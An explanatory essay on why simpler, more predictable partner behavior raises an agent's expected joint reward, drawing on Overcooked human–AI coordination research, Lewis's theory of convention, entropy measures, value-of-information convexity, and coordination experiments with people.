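# Why making a partner's behavior simpler raises an agent's expected joint reward

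## What does it mean for a partner's behavior to be simple?

Two cooks work in a kitchen where the only floor is a narrow ring around a central counter, and both have to go back and forth between two opposite corners. If one walks clockwise and the other counterclockwise, they meet and one has to back up, but neither has to wait if both walk in the same direction. So each cook needs some idea of where the other is about to go.

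The claim is that an agent that shares a reward with a partner, and can adapt its actions to the partner's, usually earns more when the partner's behavior is simpler. An agent here is a program that chooses actions, typically one that learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The partner is usually a person and sometimes another program. The claim draws on game theory, the philosophy of convention, and a branch of artificial intelligence that studies teamwork between strangers. "Simpler" has at least four meanings, and a partner can be simple in one sense but very hard to understand in another.

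### The kitchen and its rules

The ring-shaped kitchen is part of a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players share a small grid and control chefs who cook and serve dishes. At each timestep, a player can take one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the player faces (putting an onion on a counter, for instance). Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 timesteps. A player then has to put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. Carroll and colleagues scored their teams over 400 timesteps.

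Only the delivery counts toward the score, so the game is slow to learn from scratch. To help, researchers tend to add small bonuses during training for useful steps such as placing an onion in the pot. Carroll and colleagues gradually reduced these bonuses to zero as training went on.

They used five layouts, which Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) still used for testing in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. Cramped Room is a tight shared space where the players easily collide, so single steps and turn-taking are the difficult part. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup, and the pair has to work out that division of labor. Coordination Ring is the kitchen described above, where a player has to match the partner's direction. Forced Coordination separates the players, so they can't collide, but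 neither can serve a dish alone and they have to plan together what to hand over and when. In Counter Circuit, players do better by passing onions across the counter than by carrying them around it, but this strategy is easy to miss and fails unless the partner is there to pick them up.

An agent needs to predict quite different things in different layouts. In Cramped Room it needs to predict the partner's next step, in Coordination Ring the partner's direction of travel, and in Counter Circuit whether the partner has learned to pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it.

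### Rewards, policies and conventions

Overcooked is a shared-reward game, which Carroll and colleagues call a common-payoff game. Every outcome gives both players the same number, called the joint reward, and training pushes the agent to maximize it. The joint reward may leave out things the human cares about. For example, a cook with a bad knee may hate taking the long way round the ring, but the soup still earns 20 points.

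A human's unexpected mistake can help an agent that is competing with them, but it hurts both when they share a reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative tree, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 because it assumes the human will pick the best option there. When the human picks the other option, both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

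A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "When the pot ahead is full, go clockwise with probability 0.9" is part of a cook's policy. A best response is the action or policy that earns the most given the partner's behavior. The two-direction game, an invented example, reduces the ring kitchen to a single simultaneous choice of direction. The pair scores 10 points if both walk clockwise, 6 if both walk counterclockwise, and 0 otherwise. If the partner goes clockwise with probability $p$, clockwise earns $10p$ on average and counterclockwise earns $6(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 3/8$, so clockwise is the best response whenever $p$ is higher.

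An agent's best action depends on the given partner's behavior. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in Asymmetric Advantages where the ideal plan is for the human to add an onion to a half-filled pot while the agent delivers a finished soup. But the human is standing near the plates and is evidently about to fetch one and deliver the soup instead. An agent that plans for an ideal partner also goes to get a plate and leaves the pot half full, though the same move would be right with a human who was about to add the onion.

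Both ways round the ring are conventions in the sense the philosopher David Lewis gave the word in *Convention* (1969). On his first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right is the standard example. A convention perpetuates itself because past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and that expectation gives them a reason to conform again. It is also arbitrary, since another pattern could have served the same purpose. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's conventions correspond to the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of a simple coordination game, which are pairs of definite choices that neither player wants to depart from alone.

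A convention can be arbitrary and still be worse than an alternative. Lewis requires only that it be good enough for each person to follow it if the others do, so walking counterclockwise for 6 points qualifies even though 10 are available. Convention lock-in means staying with such a convention because the pair expects to lose more than it gains by changing.

Lewis's fuller definition adds that the pattern must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows of it, and so on. This condition is hard to apply when one party is a trained program, but it is disputed even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) names Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among its critics. This section needs only a looser definition, in which a convention is one of several workable ways of coordinating, kept up because each side expects the other to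 follow it. For a program, "expects" need only mean that its policy fails unless the partner plays the matching part.

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with a partner one has not trained with and cannot control. A cook working with a last-minute substitute, for example, can't rely on the conventions built up with a regular partner. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and researchers have since extended it to agents built on language models. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the problem: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common objective. It gives the example of drop-in soccer, where strangers form a team on the spot. A player may guess that a fast teammate will make a good striker, but can't teach the others a set of plays before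 the game.

### Four things "simpler" can mean

The most familiar measure is action entropy, which states in bits how spread out a partner's actions are:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of occasions on which the partner takes action $a$. If a cook walks clockwise on 80 percent of laps and counterclockwise on the rest, the entropy is $0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32$, or about 0.72 bits. The entropy is zero if the cook always walks clockwise and 1 bit, the maximum for two options, if the cook picks each direction half the time. If all six Overcooked actions are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.58 bits.

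Action entropy does not depend on why the partner's actions vary. Suppose a cook walks clockwise when the pot is full and counterclockwise when it is not, and the pot is full half the time. The action entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a cook who chooses a direction by tossing a coin before every lap. But a colleague who can see the pot can predict exactly what the first cook will do and can only guess what the second will do. The first cook's variation is responsive, meaning it depends on the situation, while the second's is unstructured, meaning it depends on nothing relevant to the task.

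Conditional entropy separates the two. It is the spread that remains in the partner's actions once the agent has used everything it can observe:

$$H(A \mid O) = \sum_o p(o)\,H(A \mid O = o)$$

One calculates the entropy of the partner's actions for each observation $o$ the agent might make, then averages over the observations. The result is zero for the pot-watcher and still 1 bit for the coin-tosser. If the pot-watcher goes the wrong way on one lap in ten, whatever the state of the pot, the result is about 0.47 bits.

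Real conventions often work like the pot rule. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut local calls off after three minutes, and residents settled on the rule that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. A resident who had placed half of the interrupted calls would ring back half the time, which is one bit of action entropy. But the other person knew who had placed the call, so they had no doubt about what the resident would do.

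Conditional entropy depends on both the partner's behavior and what the agent can observe. The pot-watcher's conditional entropy is one bit for an agent that can't see the pot and zero for one that can, even though the partner behaves the same way in both cases. The gain from prediction is the reward added when the agent foresees what the partner would have done anyway. If the coin-tosser stops using the coin and always walks clockwise, the agent can foresee more, but the partner's behavior has also changed. The gain from changed behavior is the reward added or lost because of that change. In the two-direction game, the reward also depends on which direction the former coin-tosser settles on, because one gives a reward of 10 and the other 6.

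The formula also gives a floor. It assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from what it observes, and an agent with a bad model of its partner will do worse.

A partner's behavior can also be simpler in the sense of being stationary, meaning that its policy does not change over time or in reaction to the agent, so what the agent has learned about it stays true. Carroll and colleagues modeled their human players as stationary and listed this as a limitation of the study, since real people learn as they play. Ahmad and colleagues used partner programs whose policies are hidden from the agent but fixed within each episode. A stationary partner's actions can still depend on what the agent does. For example, a cook who always steps aside when blocked is following one fixed rule, but is no longer stationary after losing patience and adopting a new one.

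In the remaining sense, a partner's behavior is simple if an agent can predict it while keeping track of very little. Some policies depend only on the current state of the kitchen, while others depend on a long history. The imitation models that Carroll and colleagues trained on human play are nearly of the first kind. They use the current state to give a probability for each action, except that a patch triggers a random move after three or more timesteps stuck in the same position. A policy can also be simple because it belongs to a short list. Mirsky and colleagues describe a common method in which the agent starts with a set of hypothetical types, each with its own policy, and updates its belief about which type it has met as it observes the partner's actions. One research group took its types from programs that students had written for a class assignment. If half of all substitute cooks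 always walk clockwise and the other half always walk counterclockwise, a new cook's first step removes the one bit of uncertainty about their type, so the second step adds no information.

These properties come apart easily. The table works through five cooks who choose a direction once per lap.

| The cook's rule | Action entropy | Conditional entropy | Does the rule stay the same? | What the rule depends on |
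|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes | Nothing |
| Toss a fair coin each lap | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes | Nothing |
| Clockwise if the pot is full (half the time), otherwise counterclockwise | 1 bit | 0 bits if the agent sees the pot | Yes | The pot |
| Two laps clockwise, two counterclockwise, repeat | 1 bit | 0 bits if the agent remembers two laps, 1 bit if it remembers one | Yes | The last two laps |
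| Always clockwise, then one day always counterclockwise | 0 bits on either side of the switch | 0 bits except around the switch | No | Nothing visible |

The coin-tosser is the hardest of the five to walk with, despite following about the simplest rule anyone could write down. The cook who repeats two clockwise laps and then two counterclockwise laps is perfectly regular, but an agent that remembers only the previous lap can predict this cook no better than the coin-tosser, because a clockwise lap is followed equally often by either direction. The cook in the last row looks as simple as the cook in the first row until the day of the switch, when everything the agent has learned about direction becomes wrong.

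Low action entropy implies low conditional entropy, but the reverse does not hold. Conditional entropy can never exceed action entropy, because extra information does not on average make the partner harder to predict. Reducing action entropy to zero therefore also reduces conditional entropy to zero, but it removes any variation in the partner's actions that depended on the pot.

Simplicity here describes a partner's behavior, not the person. An experienced chef may walk clockwise on every lap because a new colleague is watching, while a beginner may wander. A partner who keeps to a convention also still has plenty to decide. Lewis points out that agreeing on where to meet does not settle whether to walk or ride there. Similarly, a cook who always goes clockwise still chooses what to carry and when to set out.

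The same distinction explains how an agent could simplify a partner it does not control. In ad hoc teamwork, as Mirsky and colleagues define it, the agent cannot rewrite a teammate's policy, but its actions can influence what the teammate does under that policy. Suppose a cook's rule is to take whichever way round is clear. If the agent always blocks the counterclockwise way and leaves the clockwise way open, the cook will go clockwise on every lap. The cook's action entropy falls to zero, although its policy is just as complicated as before.

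## Why does a less varied partner raise the reward of an agent that responds well?

An agent may know how often its partner takes each action without knowing which action comes next. It can then work out what each of its own actions would earn on average and take the best one. The most it can expect to earn is

$$V(p) = \max_a \sum_b p(b)\,R(a,b)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the partner's action, $p(b)$ is the probability that the partner takes action $b$, and $R(a,b)$ is the joint reward. In the two-direction game, matching is worth 10 points clockwise and 6 counterclockwise, so the formula becomes $V(p) = \max(10p,\ 6(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner walks clockwise.

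### The shape of V

On a graph of the agent's average reward against $p$, each of the agent's actions is a straight line. The reward for walking clockwise rises from 0 at $p = 0$ to 10 at $p = 1$, while the reward for walking counterclockwise falls from 6 to 0. The agent chooses the action with the higher average reward, so $V$ falls from 6 to 3.75 at $p = 3/8$, where the lines cross, and then rises to 10.

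This lopsided V shape is convex, which means that a straight line drawn between any two points on the graph never passes below it. The highest of several straight lines always has this property. To see why, suppose the agent faces partner $p$ with probability $\lambda$ and partner $q$ otherwise. If it can't tell which one it has, it needs a single action for both. If it can tell, it can choose the best action for each, which is never worse:

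$$V(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q) \le \lambda V(p) + (1-\lambda) V(q)$$

Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of partners, so the average of $V$ over a set of partners is at least as high as $V$ for the average partner. A cook who tosses a coin before each lap is the average of one who always walks clockwise and one who always walks counterclockwise. The agent earns 5 with the coin-tosser, but 10 and 6 with the two predictable cooks, an average of 8.

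Economists know this result from the theory of the value of information. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define $V$ the same way and note that it is convex because it is the maximum of straight-line functions. In their model the unknown is a "state of nature", such as tomorrow's weather, rather than a partner's move. The same mathematics applies as long as the partner's move, like the weather, doesn't depend on what the agent does.

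Conversely, every convex function made of finitely many flat pieces is the $V$ of some decision problem (*Revealed Convex Preference*, 2026). So we can infer very little about the size of the benefit from convexity alone. A more predictable partner could raise the expected reward by 5 points or by a hundredth of a point, depending on the rewards in the game.

### Splitting the benefit into two gains

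If the cook who tosses a coin starts walking clockwise on every lap, the agent's average reward rises from 5 to 10. Part of that rise comes from better prediction and part from the change in the cook's behavior. We can separate the two by having the cook still toss the coin but tell the agent the result before each lap. The agent then matches the cook every time and earns 10 on half the laps and 6 on the other half, which averages 8.

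| Partner's behavior | What the agent knows before each lap | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise on half the laps | Only the odds | 5 |
| Clockwise on half the laps | The partner's next direction | 8 |
| Always clockwise | The partner's next direction | 10 |
| Always counterclockwise | The partner's next direction | 6 |

The gain from prediction is therefore 3 points. The gain from changed behavior is 2 points if the cook settles on clockwise and −2 if the cook settles on counterclockwise. The total gain is 5 points for clockwise and 1 point for counterclockwise.

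In general, write $M(b) = \max_a R(a,b)$ for the best the agent can do when it knows the partner will play $b$. If a partner with odds $p$ settles on a single action $b^*$, the change in the agent's reward is

$$M(b^*) - V(p) = \Big[\sum_b p(b)M(b) - V(p)\Big] + \Big[M(b^*) - \sum_b p(b)M(b)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from prediction. It is never negative, because an agent that knows the partner's next move can always ignore it. The second bracket is the gain from changed behavior, which can be positive or negative. It averages to zero if the partner is as likely to settle on each action as it was to take that action before. The agent is therefore guaranteed to benefit on average, but not in every case. For example, if a partner who walked clockwise on nine laps in ten switches to always walking counterclockwise, the agent's reward falls from 9 to 6.

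The gain from prediction also doesn't always rise with action entropy. In the two-direction game, the gain is the smaller of $10p$ and $6(1-p)$. It peaks at 3.75 points when $p = 3/8$, where the agent has no preference between the two directions. Action entropy peaks at $p = 1/2$, where the gain is only 3. De Lara and Gossner show more generally that information is worth most to an agent that is undecided between actions, since even weak evidence can settle the choice.

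*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents Frankel and Kamenica's (2019) result that every measure of uncertainty that is concave (the mirror image of convex) and equals zero under certainty is exactly the loss from not knowing in some decision problem. Entropy is one such measure, but the decision problem it corresponds to may not be the one the agent faces.

### Partial foresight

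Partners rarely announce their moves, but they do give hints. Suppose the coin-tossing cook glances in one direction before setting off, and goes that way four times in five. After a clockwise glance, the agent goes clockwise and earns 8 points on average. After a counterclockwise glance, the agent goes counterclockwise and earns 4.8 on average. Its overall average is 6.4, which is 1.4 points more than it would earn without the hint.

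Suppose the glance is right only 60 percent of the time. After a counterclockwise glance, the partner still goes clockwise with probability 0.4. Clockwise then earns 4 and counterclockwise 3.6, so the agent goes clockwise whatever it sees. Its average reward is 5, the same as without the glance. In this game, a glance raises the reward only if it is right more than 62.5 percent of the time. De Lara and Gossner prove that, in general, information has positive value if and only if there is some chance that one of the actions that were best without it will no longer be best.

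So a partner can become easier to predict without raising the agent's expected reward, but that reward can't fall if the agent uses the hint correctly. Blackwell's work of the early 1950s, which *Revealed Convex Preference* builds on, identifies when one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem. The more reliable glance meets this condition when compared with the less reliable one, so an agent can do at least as well with it in every kitchen.

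Predicting a partner's next move can also improve several decisions at once. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies a decision-maker who faces a second choice whose payoff is added to that of the first. Information never has negative value in either choice, so it is worth at least as much for both together as for one alone. If a cook has to choose both a direction and a pot, and both choices depend on the partner's next move, predicting that move helps at least as much as it would if the cook chose only a direction.

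### When a mismatch does damage

So far a mismatch has only wasted a lap. Suppose instead that the cooks collide and lose 20 points, and that the agent can also stay at its own counter and do a job that earns 4 points whatever the partner does. Walking clockwise now earns

$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

which exceeds 4 only when $p$ is above 0.8. The clockwise plan is worth more than twice as much as the solo job when it works, but it isn't worth trying with a partner who goes along with it only three times in four.

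Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, give the general form of this threshold. If a joint action earns $a$ when both take part and $b$ for someone who tries it alone, and the safe action earns $c$, the required confidence is

$$p^* = \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

With the kitchen's numbers, this is $(4+20)/(10+20) = 0.8$. Walking counterclockwise earns less when it works, so the partner has to walk counterclockwise with an even higher probability, above $24/26$, or about 0.92.

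The graph of $V$ is now flat in the middle, at a height of 4, where the agent works alone. It rises to 6 at the left edge and 10 at the right. (De Lara and Gossner's example, in which the decision-maker chooses among $3(1-p)$, 2 and $5p/2$, has the same shape.) Small improvements in the partner's predictability don't raise the reward on the flat stretch. If the partner goes from walking clockwise half the time to three quarters of the time, their action entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81, but the agent stays at its counter and earns 4 in both cases. The glance that was right four times in five added 1.4 points when a mismatch was harmless, but now it adds nothing. A glance that is right 95 percent of the time adds 2.6 points.

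But a completely predictable partner now brings a larger benefit. The agent earns 4 with a coin-tosser and would earn 8 with full foresight, a gain of 4 points instead of 3. The gain is larger because the collision penalty reduces what the agent earns with an unpredictable partner but not with one it can match every time.

### Strategic uncertainty in experiments with people

In the examples above, the agent knows the partner's odds. Two people who meet in a coordination game usually don't know each other's odds, even if both understand the rules. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. The game has several stable outcomes, and neither player knows which one the other is aiming for.

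*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments in which each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. Crawford (1991) describes them in detail in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each level of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each level of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only $0.10.

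Every student did best if all of them chose 7, and none could then gain by choosing a different number. But within ten rounds, 72 percent of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, and 96 percent chose the highest effort by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood what the best outcome was, but the stages differed in how much they lost by misjudging one another.

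The number of other players matters because any one of them can spoil the outcome. A player choosing between efforts 7 and 1 can earn $0.70 for certain with effort 1. Effort 7 earns at least that much on average only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else chooses 7. With one partner, that partner has to choose 7 at least half the time. With 15 others who decide independently, each has to choose it at least about 95.5 percent of the time.

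Some of the same students later played in pairs. When each student kept the same partner, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, effort drifted with no clear trend. This fits the idea that people take on a risky joint action once they can predict their partner. But a player can also influence a fixed partner. A student might choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to encourage the other to follow, and Crawford thinks such long-term strategies help explain the fixed pairs' behavior. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the gain from predicting a partner from the gain from changing how the partner behaves.

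Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested the confidence threshold more directly. In their main treatment, 70 students each played 16 two-person games per round for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player earned 90 points if both took the risky action and 60 if both played safe. The payoffs for a mismatch varied between games, which changed how confident a player had to be in the partner before the risky action paid off. In one game, a mismatch gave the risky player 40 points and the safe player 85, so the required confidence was 0.8, the same as in the collision example. The table gives six of the 16 games.

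| Confidence required | Took the risky action in round 1 | Took the risky action in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.53 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

People mostly took the risky action when it required little confidence and mostly gave it up when it required a lot, and the difference grew with experience. The exception was the game that required a confidence of 0.8, where half the students were still taking the risky action at the end. This may be because a player who took the risk when their partner didn't lost only 20 points compared with both playing safe, the smallest such loss in the experiment. Aversion to risk doesn't seem to explain the overall pattern. In a second treatment, Dal Bó and colleagues paid students in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, and by round 15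 behavior did not differ significantly between the two treatments in any of the 16 games.

The threshold poorly predicts what any particular group will do. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In games where the required confidence was between 0.5 and 0.9, the share taking the risky action in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Where it was 0.8, the share tended to be higher in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often. Students who played one game per round also took the risky action more often than those who played 16. These results are consistent with the formula for $V$, which gives the best action for known odds but doesn't predict what odds people will assume.

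*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) found that messages about intended moves significantly increased coordination in a game where both players want to match but each prefers a different match. *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), by the same group, found that one-way messages made the best joint outcome more common in games with a cooperative strategy. A message makes the sender easier to predict, but it may also change what the sender does, since taking the risky action is safer after announcing it. So these experiments don't isolate the gain from prediction either.

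Krafft and colleagues studied a case closer to that of an artificial agent. They used choices people had made in an earlier experiment about a butcher and a baker, who could each sell their own goods for a sure profit or work together on hot dogs, which paid only on good days and only if both joined in. The participants knew different amounts about what the other merchant had heard about that day's price. Krafft and colleagues then simulated an agent that played against these recorded choices and best-responded to a model of how people act on such knowledge. The agent did well whether joining in required low or high confidence that the partner would join too, and did worse than always playing safe only when the required confidence was very high. A simpler agent that joined in whenever it knew the day was good did well only when little confidence was required. Krafft and colleagues call the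 results suggestive because the data set was small and they had no separate data to test the model on.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The formula for $V$ assumes that the agent and its partner share a reward and move at the same time, and that the agent knows the probability of each of the partner's actions and best-responds to them. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

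Convexity comes from the agent's ability to choose its direction. If the agent always walks clockwise, its reward is $10p$, which is linear in $p$. It earns 5 with the coin-tosser, 10 with a partner who always walks clockwise and 0 with one who always walks counterclockwise. The last two rewards also average 5, so making the partner more predictable doesn't raise this agent's average reward.

An agent that can choose but has the wrong odds may not benefit from a more predictable partner. Suppose the coin-tosser switches to always walking counterclockwise, but the agent still believes the odds are even. The agent keeps going clockwise, and its reward falls from 5 to 0, even though the partner is now completely predictable. The agent has to learn the new odds before it benefits, and learning them takes resources.

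The two decision trees that Carroll and colleagues used to compare competition with cooperation show why wrong expectations are especially harmful when players share a reward. The competitive agent plans for the worst, so it gets at least the 3 points it expects, whereas the cooperative agent plans for the best and gets at most the 8 points it expects. If the human takes the 8-point option with probability $q$ and the 1-point option otherwise, the branch is worth $8q + (1-q)$ on average, or 4.5 points at even odds. An agent that uses the true odds can compare its alternatives with 4.5 points instead of 8.

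Convexity doesn't require a shared reward. Someone who always plays rock is easy to beat for an opponent who knows it, and the opponent's expected winnings are convex in the odds of each move for the same reason as the cook's expected reward. A shared reward changes who benefits from predictability. A competitor loses by being predictable and so has a reason to randomize, but a partner with a shared reward gets the same score as the agent, so whenever greater predictability raises the agent's score, it raises the partner's too.

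Predicting the partner is valuable because both players move at the same time. If the agent can wait and see which way the partner sets off, it earns 8 even with the coin-tosser, and the only gain left is from changed behavior. If the partner waits and follows the agent, the agent goes clockwise and both get 10, whatever the partner would have done alone. Overcooked falls between simultaneous and turn-based play, since the players act at the same time at every step but can watch each other over hundreds of steps.

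The argument extends to a whole game of this kind if $a$ and $b$ stand for entire policies rather than single moves. If the partner picks a policy at random before the game starts, the average score of any agent policy is linear in the probabilities, and the best achievable score is convex as before. The agent's policy can also adjust to what the partner does, so the agent can get part of the gain from prediction without knowing the partner's policy in advance. If the partner always walks one way, the agent sees the direction on the first lap and only that lap is at risk, whereas every lap is at risk if the partner tosses a coin before each one.

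The formula also assumes that the rewards stay fixed when the partner's behavior changes. That is reasonable if the cook decides by coin toss, since the toss doesn't depend on the state of the kitchen, but not if the cook changes direction because a pot is full.

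## Is less variation always better for coordination?

Less variation in a partner's behavior can lower the pair's reward. In the two-direction game, suppose a cook walks clockwise on seven laps in ten. The cook's action entropy is 0.88 bits, and the pair averages 7 points a lap if the agent always walks clockwise. If the cook switches to walking counterclockwise on every lap, the entropy falls to zero and the agent can match every time, but each match is worth only 6 points, so the pair earns one point less per lap.

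An agent that could foresee the original cook's direction would earn 8.8 points, so prediction adds 1.8 points and the change in behavior subtracts 2.8. Any cook who walks clockwise more than 60 percent of the time is a better partner than one who always walks counterclockwise. At 60 percent, the action entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum.

A small change in habits can also lower entropy and reward together. If the coin-tossing cook walks clockwise on only three laps in eight, the action entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.95, and the agent's reward falls from 5 to 3.75, the lowest value in the game. If the cook instead walks clockwise on five laps in eight, the entropy is again 0.95 bits, but the reward rises to 6.25. Entropy depends only on how lopsided the odds are, while the reward also depends on which direction they favor. This is consistent with the convexity of $V$, which rules out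 a loss only on average, since 3.75 and 6.25 average exactly 5.

### Variation that follows the task

In these examples, the cook's direction didn't depend on the state of the kitchen. Suppose instead that the ring has a pot on each side, and that only one pot is ready on each lap, each half the time. The partner can see which one, but the agent can't. The pair earns 10 points if both go to the ready pot and nothing otherwise. A responsive partner always heads for the ready pot, so they go clockwise half the time and have an action entropy of 1 bit. A fixed partner always goes clockwise and has an action entropy of zero.

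| Partner | Agent sees the partner set off, then chooses | Agent chooses blind |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 10 | 5 |
| Fixed | 5 | 5 |

An agent that can watch its partner before choosing a direction should follow that partner. Following the responsive partner takes the agent to the ready pot on every lap, while following the fixed partner takes it there on half the laps. An agent that has to choose without watching matches the responsive partner's direction half the time. It can match the fixed partner on every lap, but both then go to the wrong pot half the time.

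So the watching agent earns twice as much with the partner whose actions vary more. The variation does no harm because the partner's first step shows where they are going, which makes the conditional entropy zero. The agent should want low conditional entropy. Low action entropy is one way to get it, but in this kitchen it halves the agent's reward. An agent trained with a bonus for reducing its partner's action entropy would prefer the fixed partner if the bonus were more than 5 points per bit.

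Even conditional entropy doesn't show which partner is better, because it is zero for the fixed partner too. The agent can become certain of its partner's next move because it sees more, or because the partner has stopped reacting to the pots. Seeing more never hurts an agent that responds well, but in this game the watching agent earns 5 fewer points a lap when its partner stops reacting.

A fixed partner can be better if the agent has too little information about where a responsive partner will go. Suppose that going to the wrong pot together earns 4 points instead of nothing, perhaps because the cooks can prepare the next soup there. The pair then averages 7 points with the fixed partner, while a blind agent with the responsive partner still averages 5. If the agent gets a hint about the responsive partner's direction that is right with probability $q$, following it earns $10q$ points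 on average, so the agent does better with the responsive partner when $q$ is above 0.7.

This predicts that human partners will keep their behavior regular when they can't observe each other, and will be able to tolerate more variation when they can. Psychologists who study joint action, in which people coordinate their movements to achieve something together, have run experiments relevant to both predictions.

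### Steady timing with a hidden partner

Most of these experiments concern timing. They measure variation as the standard deviation of a person's response times, which is how far those times typically fall from the person's own average. They usually measure success by asynchrony, the time between two people's responses.

Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011), in *Making oneself predictable*, had pairs of people each respond to a signal by pressing one of two keys. In two experiments the partners tried to press at the same time, and in a third they tried to press in close succession. In all three, people's timing varied less when they worked together than when they did the task alone, and the less it varied, the better they coordinated. The paper also describes pairs who did independent tasks side by side without trying to coordinate, and among them steadier timing was not associated with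 better coordination.

In *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (2013), Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues report that the relation between variability and asynchrony in the key-press data remained after they controlled for average speed. Without that control, speed alone could have explained the relation, because people also responded faster when they worked together, and fast responses tend to vary less. Vesper and colleagues think the participants sped up to become steadier.

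This evidence is correlational. Attentive pairs, for example, might be both steadier and better coordinated because they are paying attention. *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017) describes a more direct test, in which one person pressed a key and a second person then pressed another as quickly as possible. The first person tried to help the second respond quickly in the cooperative version and tried to slow them down in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, the first person's timing was much more predictable and the second person responded faster.

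The experimenters then replaced the first person with a schematic hand. Its predictability had a similar effect on the second person's speed, so subtle nonverbal cues from a human partner could not explain the result. The hand also could not adapt to the person responding to it, so this experiment comes unusually close to measuring the gain from prediction.

In the 2013 experiment, Vesper and colleagues used a longer movement and varied what the partners could see. Twelve pairs of students took part, each person with a mouse and a screen showing half of a space scene. Partners moved their cursors from the outer edges of the two screens toward a planet in the middle, sometimes around an asteroid belt, and tried to arrive at the same time. A tone sounded as each person arrived. In one condition, cardboard hid the partner and the partner's screen, and in the other both were visible.

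When the partner was hidden, people moved faster and their arrival times varied less. The test statistics correspond to standardized differences of roughly 0.8 for speed and 0.5 for variability, conventionally considered large and medium. Asynchrony, the gap between partners' arrivals, was almost the same in both conditions, although the researchers had expected people to coordinate better when they could see each other. Lower variability went with lower asynchrony, even after controlling for speed, but only when the partner was hidden.

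In *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) used nearly the same game with 16 pairs. Each person played alone, then with their partner hidden and with their partner visible (half the pairs in each order), then alone again.

| Condition | Average time to the planet | Standard deviation of that time | Average gap between arrivals |
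|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 705 ms | 152 ms | |
| Together, partner hidden | 603 ms | 108 ms | 119 ms |
| Together, partner visible | 659 ms | 125 ms | 109 ms |
| Alone, afterward | 576 ms | 111 ms | |

Timing was again steadier with a hidden partner than with a visible one (standardized difference 0.63). Compared with the first solo round, timing was steadier by 2 standard deviations with a hidden partner and by about 0.7 with a visible one. The 10-millisecond difference in the gap between arrivals was not statistically significant, but 16 pairs are too few to rule out a real benefit of that size from seeing the partner.

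The comparison with the first solo round is hard to interpret because people also got better with practice. Even in the final solo round, their timing was almost as steady as it had been with a hidden partner. Vesper and colleagues acknowledge that practice might have contributed, but consider it an unlikely explanation because steadier pairs also arrived closer together when the partner was hidden. Their key-press experiments had found a link between steadiness and synchrony only when people meant to synchronize.

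Practice can't easily explain the difference between the hidden and visible conditions, since half the pairs did the hidden condition first and the other half did it second. People may have tried to be steady when they couldn't see their partner, or their timing may have varied more when they could see their partner because they kept adjusting to what they saw. Both explanations could be true, and both fit the prediction.

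A rough calculation supports the idea that visible partners were adjusting to each other. If two people's arrival times follow bell curves with the same average and the same standard deviation, and neither reacts to the other, the average gap between them is about 1.13 times that standard deviation. This gives 122 milliseconds for hidden partners, close to the 119 in the experiment. For visible partners it gives 141 milliseconds, but the actual gap was 109. (The calculation ignores differences between the two people's average speeds, and the fact that both slowed down on the same difficult trials.)

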